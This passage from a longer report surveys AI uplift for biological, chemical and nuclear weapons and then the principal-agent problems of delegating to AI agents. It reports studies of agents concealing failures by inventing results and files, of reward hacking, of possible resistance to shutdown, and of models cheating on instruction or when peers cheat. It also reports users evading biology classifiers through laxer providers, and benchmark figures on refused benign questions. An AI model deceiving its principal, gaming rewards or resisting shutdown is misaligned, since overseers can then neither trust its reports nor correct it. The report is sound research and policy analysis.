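The strongest challenge to the skill-barrier reading comes from the trial's own records. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations and notebooks. The reanalysis focused on a design decision that participants made at a computer before one of the hands-on tasks. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group got the decision right, but only 12 of them went on to succeed. This made it look as if nearly four in five had failed because of poor laboratory skills.

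The notebooks showed that many participants had asked for several options at once, including the right one, and then used a wrong one. Only 29 started their last attempt with a design that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded (41%), about twice the rate the original figures implied. The models had often given wrong advice, and did worse when a question was badly written. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes.

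This reanalysis weakens the claim that hand skills caused most of the failures, but it doesn't show that better advice would have led to many more successes. The 29 people who chose a workable design may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The other 31 might have failed at the hands-on stage even with a workable design. Nobody has published a repeat of the trial with the newer models.

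Trials also lag behind new models. Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to one of the trial's authors, whose reflections METR (2026) published. The project took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The author recommends running such trials about every six months and thinks they may underestimate what people can do in practice. Participants had little time to learn how to use the models, and 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

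Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the replies. They also need less help to begin with. The METR article notes that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run, since researchers would have to find the experts and decide what counts as success at something new. Developers' judgements have since changed. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

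### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the dispute comes from confusing a novice's chance of success with how much AI changes that chance. Suppose the bell-maker has a 20% chance of finding the right method, a 10% chance of carrying it out well and a 50% chance of getting the metal and a foundry. If these are independent, her overall chance of success is 1%. An AI system that raises her chance of finding the method to 80% raises her overall chance to 4%. The other barriers still make her likely to fail, but they don't reduce the fourfold uplift.

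Gains in knowledge may not carry over fully to laboratory work. Novices with AI gave more than three times as many correct answers in one trial, while the best estimate for laboratory tasks in the other was 1.42 times. The two groups faced different tasks, so this is only weak evidence. The people who need the most help with the method may also tend to have the most trouble in the laboratory. The models may also have given worse advice on the laboratory tasks than on the tests, as the notebooks suggest.

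Mid-2025 models had excellent test scores but made little measurable difference to whether novices completed the physical work, so high scores do not show that a model can help a novice do it. This laboratory result is weak grounds for reassurance about the models of late 2026, because some of the failures came from mistakes that newer models seem to have stopped making. Better advice is least likely to remove the barriers of materials and organisation, and none of the trials tested whether people could overcome them.

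### From trial results to the chance of a catastrophe

The probability of an attack depends on how many people want to carry one out and who might stop them, so even a precise measure of uplift is not enough to estimate it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed specialists and skilled forecasters alongside the laboratory trial. They associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they expected many other obstacles to remain, or thought that much of the risk comes from accidents and trained scientists. Their estimates moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

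*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports far more alarming numbers. It surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. They put the chance above 10% for weapons and cyberattacks, even assuming that governments and companies take practical steps to reduce the risk.

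That figure covers more than CBRN attacks, because the category also includes malware and autonomous weapons. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a very costly cyberattack that killed nobody would count. The panelists were experts on AI and may not know much about weapons. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies.

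The answers are also hard to take literally as a set. The panel gave each of the 24 risks a chance of more than 5%, even with mitigations. If the risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes in five years would be at least 71% (1 - 0.95^24). The risks overlap, which lowers the total, but the survey is probably still a better guide to which risks worry experts most than to how likely any of them is. The experts also answered in late 2025, before Active Site had published its results.

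## What agents add to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk

In the uplift trials, people did the work with advice from models. An agent could take over some of that work by keeping a research project going for days, running specialist software, dealing with suppliers or directing an automated laboratory. Agents already do all four in other settings, at least in part, but there is no public evidence that one has helped complete a mass-casualty weapon. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, but said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

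### Research that continues for days

Several research groups use agents that review the literature, propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that these systems can support leading scientists and that some had independently reached findings that scientists had not yet published.

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions. But they still struggled with the full process of designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that laboratories use routinely. According to EconoTimes, the institute warned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work. Those models are now a year old, and in software, difficulty with long tasks is the kind of weakness that has been shrinking fastest.

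No public test shows that an agent can take a dangerous project from an idea to a workable design with little human help, though people fear this. The strongest remaining barrier is that biology is hard to predict. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, Teran's review of the field, lists poor data, biological complexity and models' inability to extrapolate beyond their training data among the significant constraints. An agent can therefore produce a plausible plan in an hour, but testing that plan takes months of laboratory work.

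### Running specialist software

Biologists use specialised AI models to predict protein structures or design new molecules. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported designing a synthetic virus with a model of this general kind, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). These tools are not agents, and they are hard to use. A researcher has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, write scripts to connect it to other programs and interpret its output.

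An agent can do much of this for someone who lacks the training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build leading models, points out in its issue brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* that an agent can increase the risk without advancing biology, by reducing the expertise people need to use existing tools. RAND tested the first stages of this work in June 2026, and the Forum takes the results to show that agents can already choose suitable tools and begin operating them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* that general coding agents have made biological software more accessible than the dedicated scientific agents of mid-2025 did.

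Some developers withhold part of a biological AI tool for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces ReproBAIT, a test of whether agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, withholding part of a tool gives less protection than its developer assumes. The Frontier Model Forum says that safeguards built into a single tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

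All this software only produces predictions. Someone still has to make the molecule, test it and recognise a bad result, and a person who depends on the agent to run the software is poorly equipped to do that.

### Dealing with suppliers

Agents have already done purchasing work for a military supply chain, as in the case of the Moscow buyer. That case involved industrial goods, and no biological case Anthropic has published includes an agent obtaining a dangerous organism or a controlled chemical.

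The Frontier Model Forum worries that agents could help with the practical side of a harmful project by coordinating tasks and changing the plan when something goes wrong. This could matter a great deal to a small group working in secret, which needs someone to do routine work such as tracking orders but cannot recruit openly.

Controls on sales limit how much an agent can help someone acquire dangerous materials. Suppliers check who their customers are, export authorities require licences, and goods have to arrive at a physical address. Governments also control many of the starting materials for chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An agent can write a convincing email, but it cannot give its principal a licence or a real laboratory. Purchases also leave records that investigators can follow, whether a person or an agent placed the order.

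### Directing automated laboratories

An agent that controls laboratory machines could reduce the need for manual skills, which many researchers regard as the main obstacle for novices. Agents can already operate these machines for routine work. In 2023, a GPT-4-based system built at Carnegie Mellon University planned well-known chemical reactions and ran them on laboratory robots. More recently, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote code that ran a standard molecular biology procedure on a real liquid-handling robot.

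The larger fear concerns cloud laboratories, which run experiments that customers submit over the internet. A person with no laboratory experience might use an agent to design an experiment, submit it to one of these laboratories and revise it based on the results. The Frontier Model Forum expects agents and cloud laboratories together to lower barriers further as more laboratories become automated and open to outside customers, but it says only that agents may be able to carry out the full process in the near future.

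Human uplift trials provide little evidence about this route, because their participants did the laboratory work by hand. The companies that own cloud laboratories can refuse a customer or an experiment. People also have to supply the materials, maintain the equipment and handle whatever the robot cannot. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, wants more screening at these points. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) writes that "AI has not yet dissolved those barriers," referring to the need for synthesised DNA, equipment and a physical laboratory.

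Automation could also cause harm that nobody intends. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, predicts that AI will increase both the amount of biological work and the number of people attempting it. Some will be hobbyists or staff at poorly funded laboratories, working without proper safety procedures. Accidents usually do less damage than a deliberate attack could, but they happen much more often, and checks on users' intentions do not prevent them.

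### Radiological and nuclear harm

An agent could do excellent research on nuclear weapons without bringing its user closer to having one, because the main obstacle is obtaining the highly enriched uranium or plutonium a weapon needs. Producing either material takes large industrial plants. Governments guard their stocks, and international inspectors monitor civilian nuclear programmes in most countries.

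Suppose a group has a 20% chance of working out a design and a one in 100,000 chance of obtaining the material. If an AI system raises the chance of a design to 80%, the group becomes four times as likely to succeed, but its chance of success only rises from one in 500,000 to one in 125,000. A government that can make its own material does not face that limit, and agents could serve as extra engineers for it, much as they did for the missile developers in Yemen.

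Radioactive material is easier to find than material for a nuclear bomb, because hospitals and industry use it. Licensing, locked storage and radiation detectors are therefore the main protections against a radiological attack. Such an attack would usually cause contamination and disruption rather than deaths on the scale of a nuclear explosion or a pandemic. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, an unreleased model materially improved only the radiological plans, but nobody had to obtain any material. The result is as good a reason to lock up radioactive sources as it is to restrict what models explain.

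### Capability thresholds

AI companies try to decide in advance how they will respond as models become more dangerous. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. They test each new model and add the safeguards if it has reached a threshold, or if they cannot rule this out by testing.

OpenAI's framework has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model is "High" if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. It is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process without human intervention once connected to the right tools and equipment. An agent could therefore be rated Critical for its autonomy even if it couldn't develop a new threat.

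In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could do web research and operate a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution. It treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way the following month.

Anthropic had made a similar choice that May, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of AI Safety Level 3. The scale is modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Level 3 was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain or make CBRN weapons, and Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 could do this. The next biological threshold was for models that could help teams that already had expertise.

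The newest models rank higher on these scales. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, which had been unclear for Opus 4. Anthropic considers its 2025 models to have been well below being able to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but for current models it finds that "the evidence is no longer certain". As a precaution, it released Claude Fable 5 with much broader restrictions on dual-use biology.

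These labels are hard to compare. A company may call a model High because tests showed a dangerous ability or because it had no tests left that could rule one out. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. A more cautious company may therefore give a stricter label to a model that is no more dangerous than a competitor's.

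A company's threshold also commits only that company. Panjabi complains that AI crossed a line in biology in 2026 and nothing followed, because no one had agreed on a response. He proposes triggers in the physical world, each with a response agreed beforehand. One is evidence that a person without advanced expertise used AI to solve experimental problems that once needed an expert's judgement. Another is an order to a DNA supplier or an automated laboratory for a dangerous sequence that AI had generated. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) applies the same "if-then" idea to specialised biological software, matching levels of hazardous ability to government responses. Triggers like Panjabi's would be better evidence of danger than an exam score, but they would come later, leaving a government that waits for them less time to act.

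### From novices to experts

Early biology safeguards for AI models aimed mainly to stop novices from copying known weapons. Novices need a lot of help and far outnumber virologists, and the models of the time could do little to help experts.

The amateur bell-maker had an overall chance of 1%. If an AI system doubles her 20% chance of finding the right method, her overall chance rises to 2%. A professional founder who wants to cast a bell in a new alloy also has a 20% chance of finding the method, but he has a 90% chance of carrying it out well and a 90% chance of getting the metal and a foundry. The same help raises his overall chance from about 16% to 32%. The founder gains about 16 percentage points and the amateur gains one, because he has already overcome the barriers that AI does not lower.

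According to the Frontier Model Forum, AI may make existing abilities easier to acquire, or it may raise the "ceiling of harm" by letting skilled people create something worse. Agents could help raise that ceiling by searching through many possible designs and coordinating several tools, which experts can already do, but only slowly.

Experts are not everyone's main concern. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security specialists in 2026, and 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. Bettelheim and Owens report that these specialists still saw help for less-skilled actors and states as AI's chief threat. There are also few experts, and very few of them want to hurt anyone. The concern about experts is best understood as an addition to the concern about novices.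 It deserves attention because safeguards designed for novices do not address it, as a set of cases from 2026 shows.

### Five biological cases

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of possible misuse of its platform related to biological weapons. It believes these are the first such cases any private company has published about its own platform. All involved working scientists, and most of the work was connected to a state. The table summarizes the cases.

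| Research | What Claude did | What the biology classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Work to strengthen the chikungunya virus, planned at a military institute | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original request for help with a grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text over several weeks | Confined the work to older, weaker models |
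| How poxviruses disable immune defences | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| A catalogue of venom toxins, and software to design new molecules from them | Helped build both | Largely did not block it |
| Redesign of toxins by computer for a national research programme | Helped with the research and wrote progress reports | Largely did not block it |

All of these projects could be beneficial. Research on bird flu could help health officials recognise a dangerous natural strain early, and the venom project explicitly aimed to find painkillers and other medicines. The poxvirus application proposed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

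The circumstances of some of the research added to Anthropic's concern. In the chikungunya case, the application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in reports to the programme funding the work. Users in all five cases also broke Anthropic's rules by using Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it, though a scientist might do this simply to use a better model.

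Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are using its models for dual-use work, and says explicitly that they are not evidence that Claude has brought a biological attack close. It judged Claude's help in the bird-flu case to be mainly clerical. Panjabi describes the same case more alarmingly, as someone asking an AI model how the virus could begin to spread between people. The research plan did concern that danger, but the models the researcher could access were not capable of expert-level biology.

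A scientist with good intentions may still be working on a harmful project. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A model that judged requests by the user's intentions would have helped them, even if it judged those intentions perfectly.

In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who directs the organisation's global biological programmes, argues that the cases move the debate from hypotheticals to evidence and warns against either dismissing them or overreacting. He is most encouraged that Anthropic detected the activity, disrupted it and improved its safeguards, and he considers the risks manageable as long as such efforts grow with the technology.

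Stiefel is right that such evidence is valuable, but his reading goes beyond the biological cases. He takes the report as clear evidence that people will try to misuse AI, while Anthropic leaves the intent of these scientists open. The disruption was also less complete than he suggests. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya work in May 2026, but the operator of the service the researchers used was back within days, and the research continued. Anthropic found these cases by searching its own systems, so we cannot tell from them how many it missed.

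### Why classifiers are not enough

The biology classifier worked as designed in all five cases. It blocked requests in the areas it covered and pushed the bird-flu researcher towards less capable models. The toxin projects went ahead because Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices away from known catastrophic weapons, and the researchers were experts working on new molecules.

Anthropic could extend the classifier to cover such work, but it would then also block searches for painkillers, because the two kinds of project can look identical in the text.

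Broad restrictions already hinder honest scientists. Researchers interviewed for NTI's spring review said that model safeguards often get in the way of beneficial work. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) measures this problem with 542 questions written by specialists. Some cover the few topics that could lead to catastrophe, others cover risky research that verified scientists should be able to do, and the rest are benign. SecureBio asks the same questions repeatedly because a model's behaviour can change after its release. In early November 2026, the share of benign questions that one of Anthropic's models answered rose from about 37% to about 57%.

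Even at 57%, the model did not answer 43% of the questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask. Many of these questions were deliberately chosen to be close to the boundary, so an ordinary biologist would be refused less often. The jump also shows that a company can change what scientists may ask from one week to the next, which makes it hard to plan a research project around a commercial model.

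### Trusted access

Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. A vaccine researcher, for example, would show who she is, where she works and what she needs the model for. The company would then relax some restrictions for her and keep the strictest ones for everyone else. SecureBio assumes this kind of arrangement in its middle group of questions.

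Trusted access lets a company lift restrictions for a hospital without lifting them for everyone. A classifier cannot determine whether a text is meant for good or harm, so the company relies instead on questions it can at least investigate. Anthropic says other leading companies have taken similar steps. It has a commercial interest in the idea, since pharmaceutical firms will pay for models that answer their questions.

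An identity check at the start would not have settled all five cases. The bird-flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, and a national programme backed the toxin researcher. In state research, the researcher's employer may be genuine and still be the reason for concern. A company then has to judge foreign institutions, often with less information than a government has, and may shut out civilian scientists because of where they live.

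Checks also have to continue after a user gets access. The account behind the poxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a company that had approved the account holder would have known nothing about the person asking the questions. This is why Anthropic wants to verify who its users are and also keep some records of how they use its models.

Trusted access programmes give verified users the most capable version of a model, with the fewest restrictions. GovAI finds that safety evaluations mostly cover the version for ordinary customers and cover trusted access programmes less consistently. It recommends evaluating the biological risks of these programmes too, and European law already requires developers to assess such risks.

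### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check for misuse without relying on any AI developer. Before filling an order, a company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and verify the customer. It can do this whether the customer learned about the sequence from an agent, a textbook or a colleague.

Screening remains voluntary in most places. Britain published guidance on it in October 2024 and has kept open the option of making it compulsory, according to EconoTimes. In the United States, a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not advanced since January when Panjabi wrote about it in October 2026. Supporters of mandatory screening and record-keeping published an open letter that June. They argue that careful companies lose money by refusing orders that careless competitors can accept.

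Screening software also has to keep up with AI, because it was built around known organisms and biological AI tools can now produce sequences that no one has seen before. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded systems can recognise some dangerous sequences that AI has altered, but that they need continual updating as design methods improve.

This screening has no bearing on chemical or radiological weapons, or on organisms that a laboratory already holds. The bird-flu researcher's group, for example, probably already had the virus. Screening is therefore most useful against newcomers, who still have to get their materials, and much less useful against established state laboratories.

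### When other providers are laxer

A company can safeguard its own models, but users can turn to another company's. The developers of the service behind the chikungunya research knew that their customers, many of them virologists, disliked Claude's refusals, so they sent sensitive requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude's safeguards held for those requests, but the customers still got answers from the other models.

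Adding another careful AI company does little to help here, because the user needs only one lax provider. But a dangerous project has to pass any later check whichever model the user chose. For example, if one company's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous projects and its competitor's stop 40%, DNA screening could still stop 90% of the projects that get past either of them.

| User's choice of model | Projects that succeed without DNA screening | Projects that succeed with it |
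|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 5% | 0.5% |
| Lax competitor | 60% | 6% |

The figures are invented, and they assume that every project needs to order DNA and would otherwise succeed. They show why biosecurity specialists emphasize screening so much. A user who moves from the careful company to the lax one becomes 12 times as likely to succeed, but screening reduces the chance at the lax company to about what it was at the careful company without screening.

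Open-weight models make the problem harder because any safeguard has to be part of the model itself. One possible safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found that it reduced the dangerous ability without much damage to the models' other abilities. The protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training by a user. It may still stop people who lack the data or skill to fine-tune a model, but it is least reliable against experts.

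Companies can also copy the abilities of one another's models without copying the safeguards, because refusals are a separate part of a model's training. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic competes with these developers, but the risk is the same whoever does the copying. Its researchers found that a model trained in this way can gain dangerous abilities in biology even if few of the answers are about biology.

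How long a careful company's restrictions matter depends partly on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. In cyber tasks, AISI found that leading open models released in 2026 performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for biology, where data and laboratory experience may matter more. If the same gap applied, open models would match the closed models of September 2026 between January and April 2027, which would leave little time to make DNA screening compulsory.

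## What a person hands over when an agent acts for them

DNA screening and trusted access guard against users who may intend harm. An honest user takes a risk too, because she lends an agent her accounts, her money and her name, and sees little of what it does with them. People have long had the same problem with lawyers, brokers and employees. Economists call it the principal-agent problem. Whoever does the work knows more about how it is going than the person they do it for, called the principal, and may want something different. The principal loses when the work doesn't serve her, and she has to spend time or money to check it.

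In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) analyzes AI agents using this theory and the common law of agency, which is the set of rules judges have developed for people who act on someone else's behalf. Kolt uses these rules to understand the problem and does not examine how courts should apply them to software.

### What the principal doesn't know and doesn't specify

An employer knows less about a job candidate's abilities than the candidate does, and later struggles to tell how well the new employee is working. The office manager has both problems with her agent. She cannot easily tell beforehand whether a general assistant can handle a specialised task, and afterwards she has mostly the agent's own report to judge the work by.

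That report may be wrong in the agent's favour. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models tasks that the models could not complete as asked. The agents typically concealed the failure. They guessed results, ran simulations with no basis, replaced a missing source with another or made up files. Adding instructions to the prompt reduced this only a little. A human agent has a legal duty to tell the principal important facts that the agent knows or should know. Kolt points out that this duty is hard to transfer to software, because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI system "knows".

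The instruction also leaves things out. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, but doesn't say which website to use, what to sell, who to sell it to or which sales tactics are acceptable. The agent could reach the target by treating customers badly, which is harder to measure than the money it makes. The law expects human agents to work out what the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes to ask.

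Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11% to get approval. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that asked about every gap in its instructions would save its user very little work, so it has to fill most of them itself.

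### Which human remedies carry over

Employers use commissions, bonuses and shares to tie a human agent's income to the principal's, but an AI agent has no income. Kolt argues that programming it to care about money would make matters worse, because it would then have interests of its own that could conflict with the user's. Pay can also give a dishonest broker a reason to serve the client, but it often wouldn't help when an AI agent botches an unfamiliar job, because the agent may be unable to do it.

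For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to pay is the reward that developers use in training, and it can fail much as a badly designed bonus does. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Users cannot fix this by changing the reward, because the developer sets it before they see the product.

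Fines, prison and shame do not deter software. A principal can still dismiss an AI agent, and in one respect this is easier than dismissing an employee, because the principal can usually cut off the agent's access at once. But shutting down an agent that runs something important can be very expensive, and Kolt warns that some agents may become able to resist shutdown.

A bad reputation does not matter to an agent, though it can drive customers away from the agent's maker. Whether agents respond to the conduct of those around them seems to depend on the model. For *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), researchers put agents into 420 teams with a peer that stayed silent or posted either an honest or a deviant message. Agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78.3% of the time with a silent peer, 45% with an honest one and 98.3% with a deviant one. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated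 and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, whatever the peer did, although GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the peer's messages. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports similar differences between models in a game about contributing tokens. With no manager and no communication, agents running on Claude cooperated 100% of the time and those running on Qwen 0%. A user may therefore influence an agent's honesty more by choosing the model than by anything she does later.

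Loyalty is harder to judge. The law forbids a human agent from profiting from the job without the principal's consent, helping the other side or misusing the principal's confidential information. An AI agent may have no interests of its own, but its developer does. A shopping agent could favour shops that pay the developer, and the user might never find out. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have thought hard about getting an agent to do what its principal wants and no more, but have neglected loyalty and the people the agent deals with. Kolt suggests presuming that an agent is disloyal unless it can explain how an action serves the user. But the explanation would come from the agent, and Guo and colleagues showed how unreliable an agent's own account can be.

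Desai and Riedl (2025) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that legal scholars take the comparison between AI agents and people too far. Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, then look for solutions in software engineering. For example, if an agent tries to order a thousand pizzas, the programming interface that the shop provides for other programs to place orders can reject the request, so no one has to motivate or punish the agent. This works well when the agent has to use such an interface, but less well when it operates a browser and sees the same pages as a human customer.

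The two sides also disagree about monitoring. Kolt expects agents to work too fast and at too large a scale for people to follow. Desai and Riedl reply that software may be easier to monitor than a person. A scaffold can record every step an agent takes, which no employer could do with a clerk, but someone still has to read the record. Kolt considers having other AI systems read it, and notes that they could fail in the same ways.

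*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) raises the further objection that this approach rests on common law and leaves out civil, religious and customary law. That matters a great deal to courts outside the English-speaking world, but less to engineers, because an incomplete instruction causes the same trouble in any legal system.

### Delegation and dishonesty

The person who delegates a task may be the dishonest one, and an obedient agent can spare her the discomfort of cheating in person. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested this. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls and reported them, earning one cent per point. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

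In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the program what to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| Examples | Trained it on one of three sets of reports: honest, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
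| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half of those who had the option delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how easily each method lets people avoid admitting to themselves that they are cheating. Someone who writes rules has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a one as a six, while someone who uses the dial only has to ask for profit.

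The 15% figure needs some care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have had a 14% chance of counting as honest. Some participants who chose middle settings may not have thought they were cheating. The main result still held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, once for a person and once for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants did not ask for more of it from the chatbot than from the person. But the machine agents were much more likely than the human agents to obey. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Many of the human agents reported the rolls honestly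 instead, even though they gave up a bonus by doing so. Swapping the instructions meant for people with those meant for machines did not change this result.

The tax experiment was closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of it to the Red Cross. This time they requested slightly more cheating from machines than from people, intending to declare 82.9% of their income through a machine and 85% through a person. The models carried out about 60% of the requests for full cheating, compared with about 95% in the die-roll task. Human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of these requests across the two tasks.

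More obedient agents can greatly increase the amount of cheating even when the people delegating to them are no more dishonest. In the die-roll task, 55 of the 390 participants, or 14%, asked the machine to cheat fully. If machines obey 95% of such requests, about 13 in every 100 delegated jobs end in full cheating, compared with four to six if human agents obey 25% to 40% of them.

### Which guardrails worked

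The researchers tried three messages to make the models more honest. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, the second was a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third was an outright ban on misreporting. They put each message either in the system instructions, which a company normally writes, or at the end of the user's request.

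Placing the prohibition at the end of the user's request worked best in both tasks. In the die-roll task, it was the only one of the six combinations that stopped GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 from cheating most of the time. GPT-4, the oldest model, responded well to all six. In the tax task, the other messages also produced mostly honest behaviour when they came at the end of the request, except with Llama.

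This is hard to turn into a safeguard. A user who wants to cheat will not add a prohibition to their own request. A company could add one automatically, but would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a separate prohibition for it. Changing what the user sees may be more practical. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people claim not to know how the machine will interpret them, and always offering the option not to delegate. After trying both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74% of participants said they would rather do such tasks themselves.

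### How far the experiments generalise

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the dice, at the researchers' expense. Larger sums would increase the temptation, but also the guilt and the fear of being caught, so the percentages probably don't apply to a company's accounts. The general pattern is more credible, because earlier research found that behaviour in die-roll tasks predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, and that behaviour in the tax game resembles real tax compliance. Köbis and colleagues also mention a ride-sharing algorithm that was set to maximise profit and prompted drivers to move to create artificial price surges.

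Most users of today's agents give written instructions rather than setting a dial, so the 25% rate of dishonest requests is more relevant than the 85% from the dial. But a written instruction such as "Make $1 million" can be just as vague as a dial setting, because it leaves the method entirely to the agent.

People avoided guilt through delegation long before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people tended to delegate to the human agents who would give the least to others. In the paper's own study, however, delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a group tries to avert a shared loss. Delegating to machines therefore does not always make people behave worse, and the design of the task matters.

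The results on obedience are the least likely to hold for newer models, because the models tested date from 2023 and 2024. On a different task, the 2026 models in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* ranged from never cheating to always cheating. Probably some current products would refuse the die-roll instructions and others would follow them.

### Limits on access, money and time

Since agents vary so much, a cautious principal limits the harm an agent could do if it behaved badly. The basic rule, least privilege, is to give an agent only the access its job requires. The agent that restocks the cupboard needs the stock spreadsheet and a way to pay, but not the payroll files. Khoo and colleagues recommend such controls because they reduce the damage if someone compromises an agent or it behaves unexpectedly.

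Applying the rule takes care because there may be several routes to the same data. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser if it has the user's password, or through a code runner if it has the right access key. Removing the Drive tool would leave the other two routes open. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a system for managing agents' permissions, therefore concentrates on which resources an agent can reach, because listing everything it must not do is much harder.

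Spending limits work best when the bank enforces them. The agent that split a $230 order between two cards could not have paid for it if it had only one card with a total limit of $200. A $200 limit on each payment would not have been enough, because an agent could still make ten payments of $190. An expiry date also helps, because it stops an agent that is still buying toner a week after the manager has forgotten about it.

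### Approval, and how people use it

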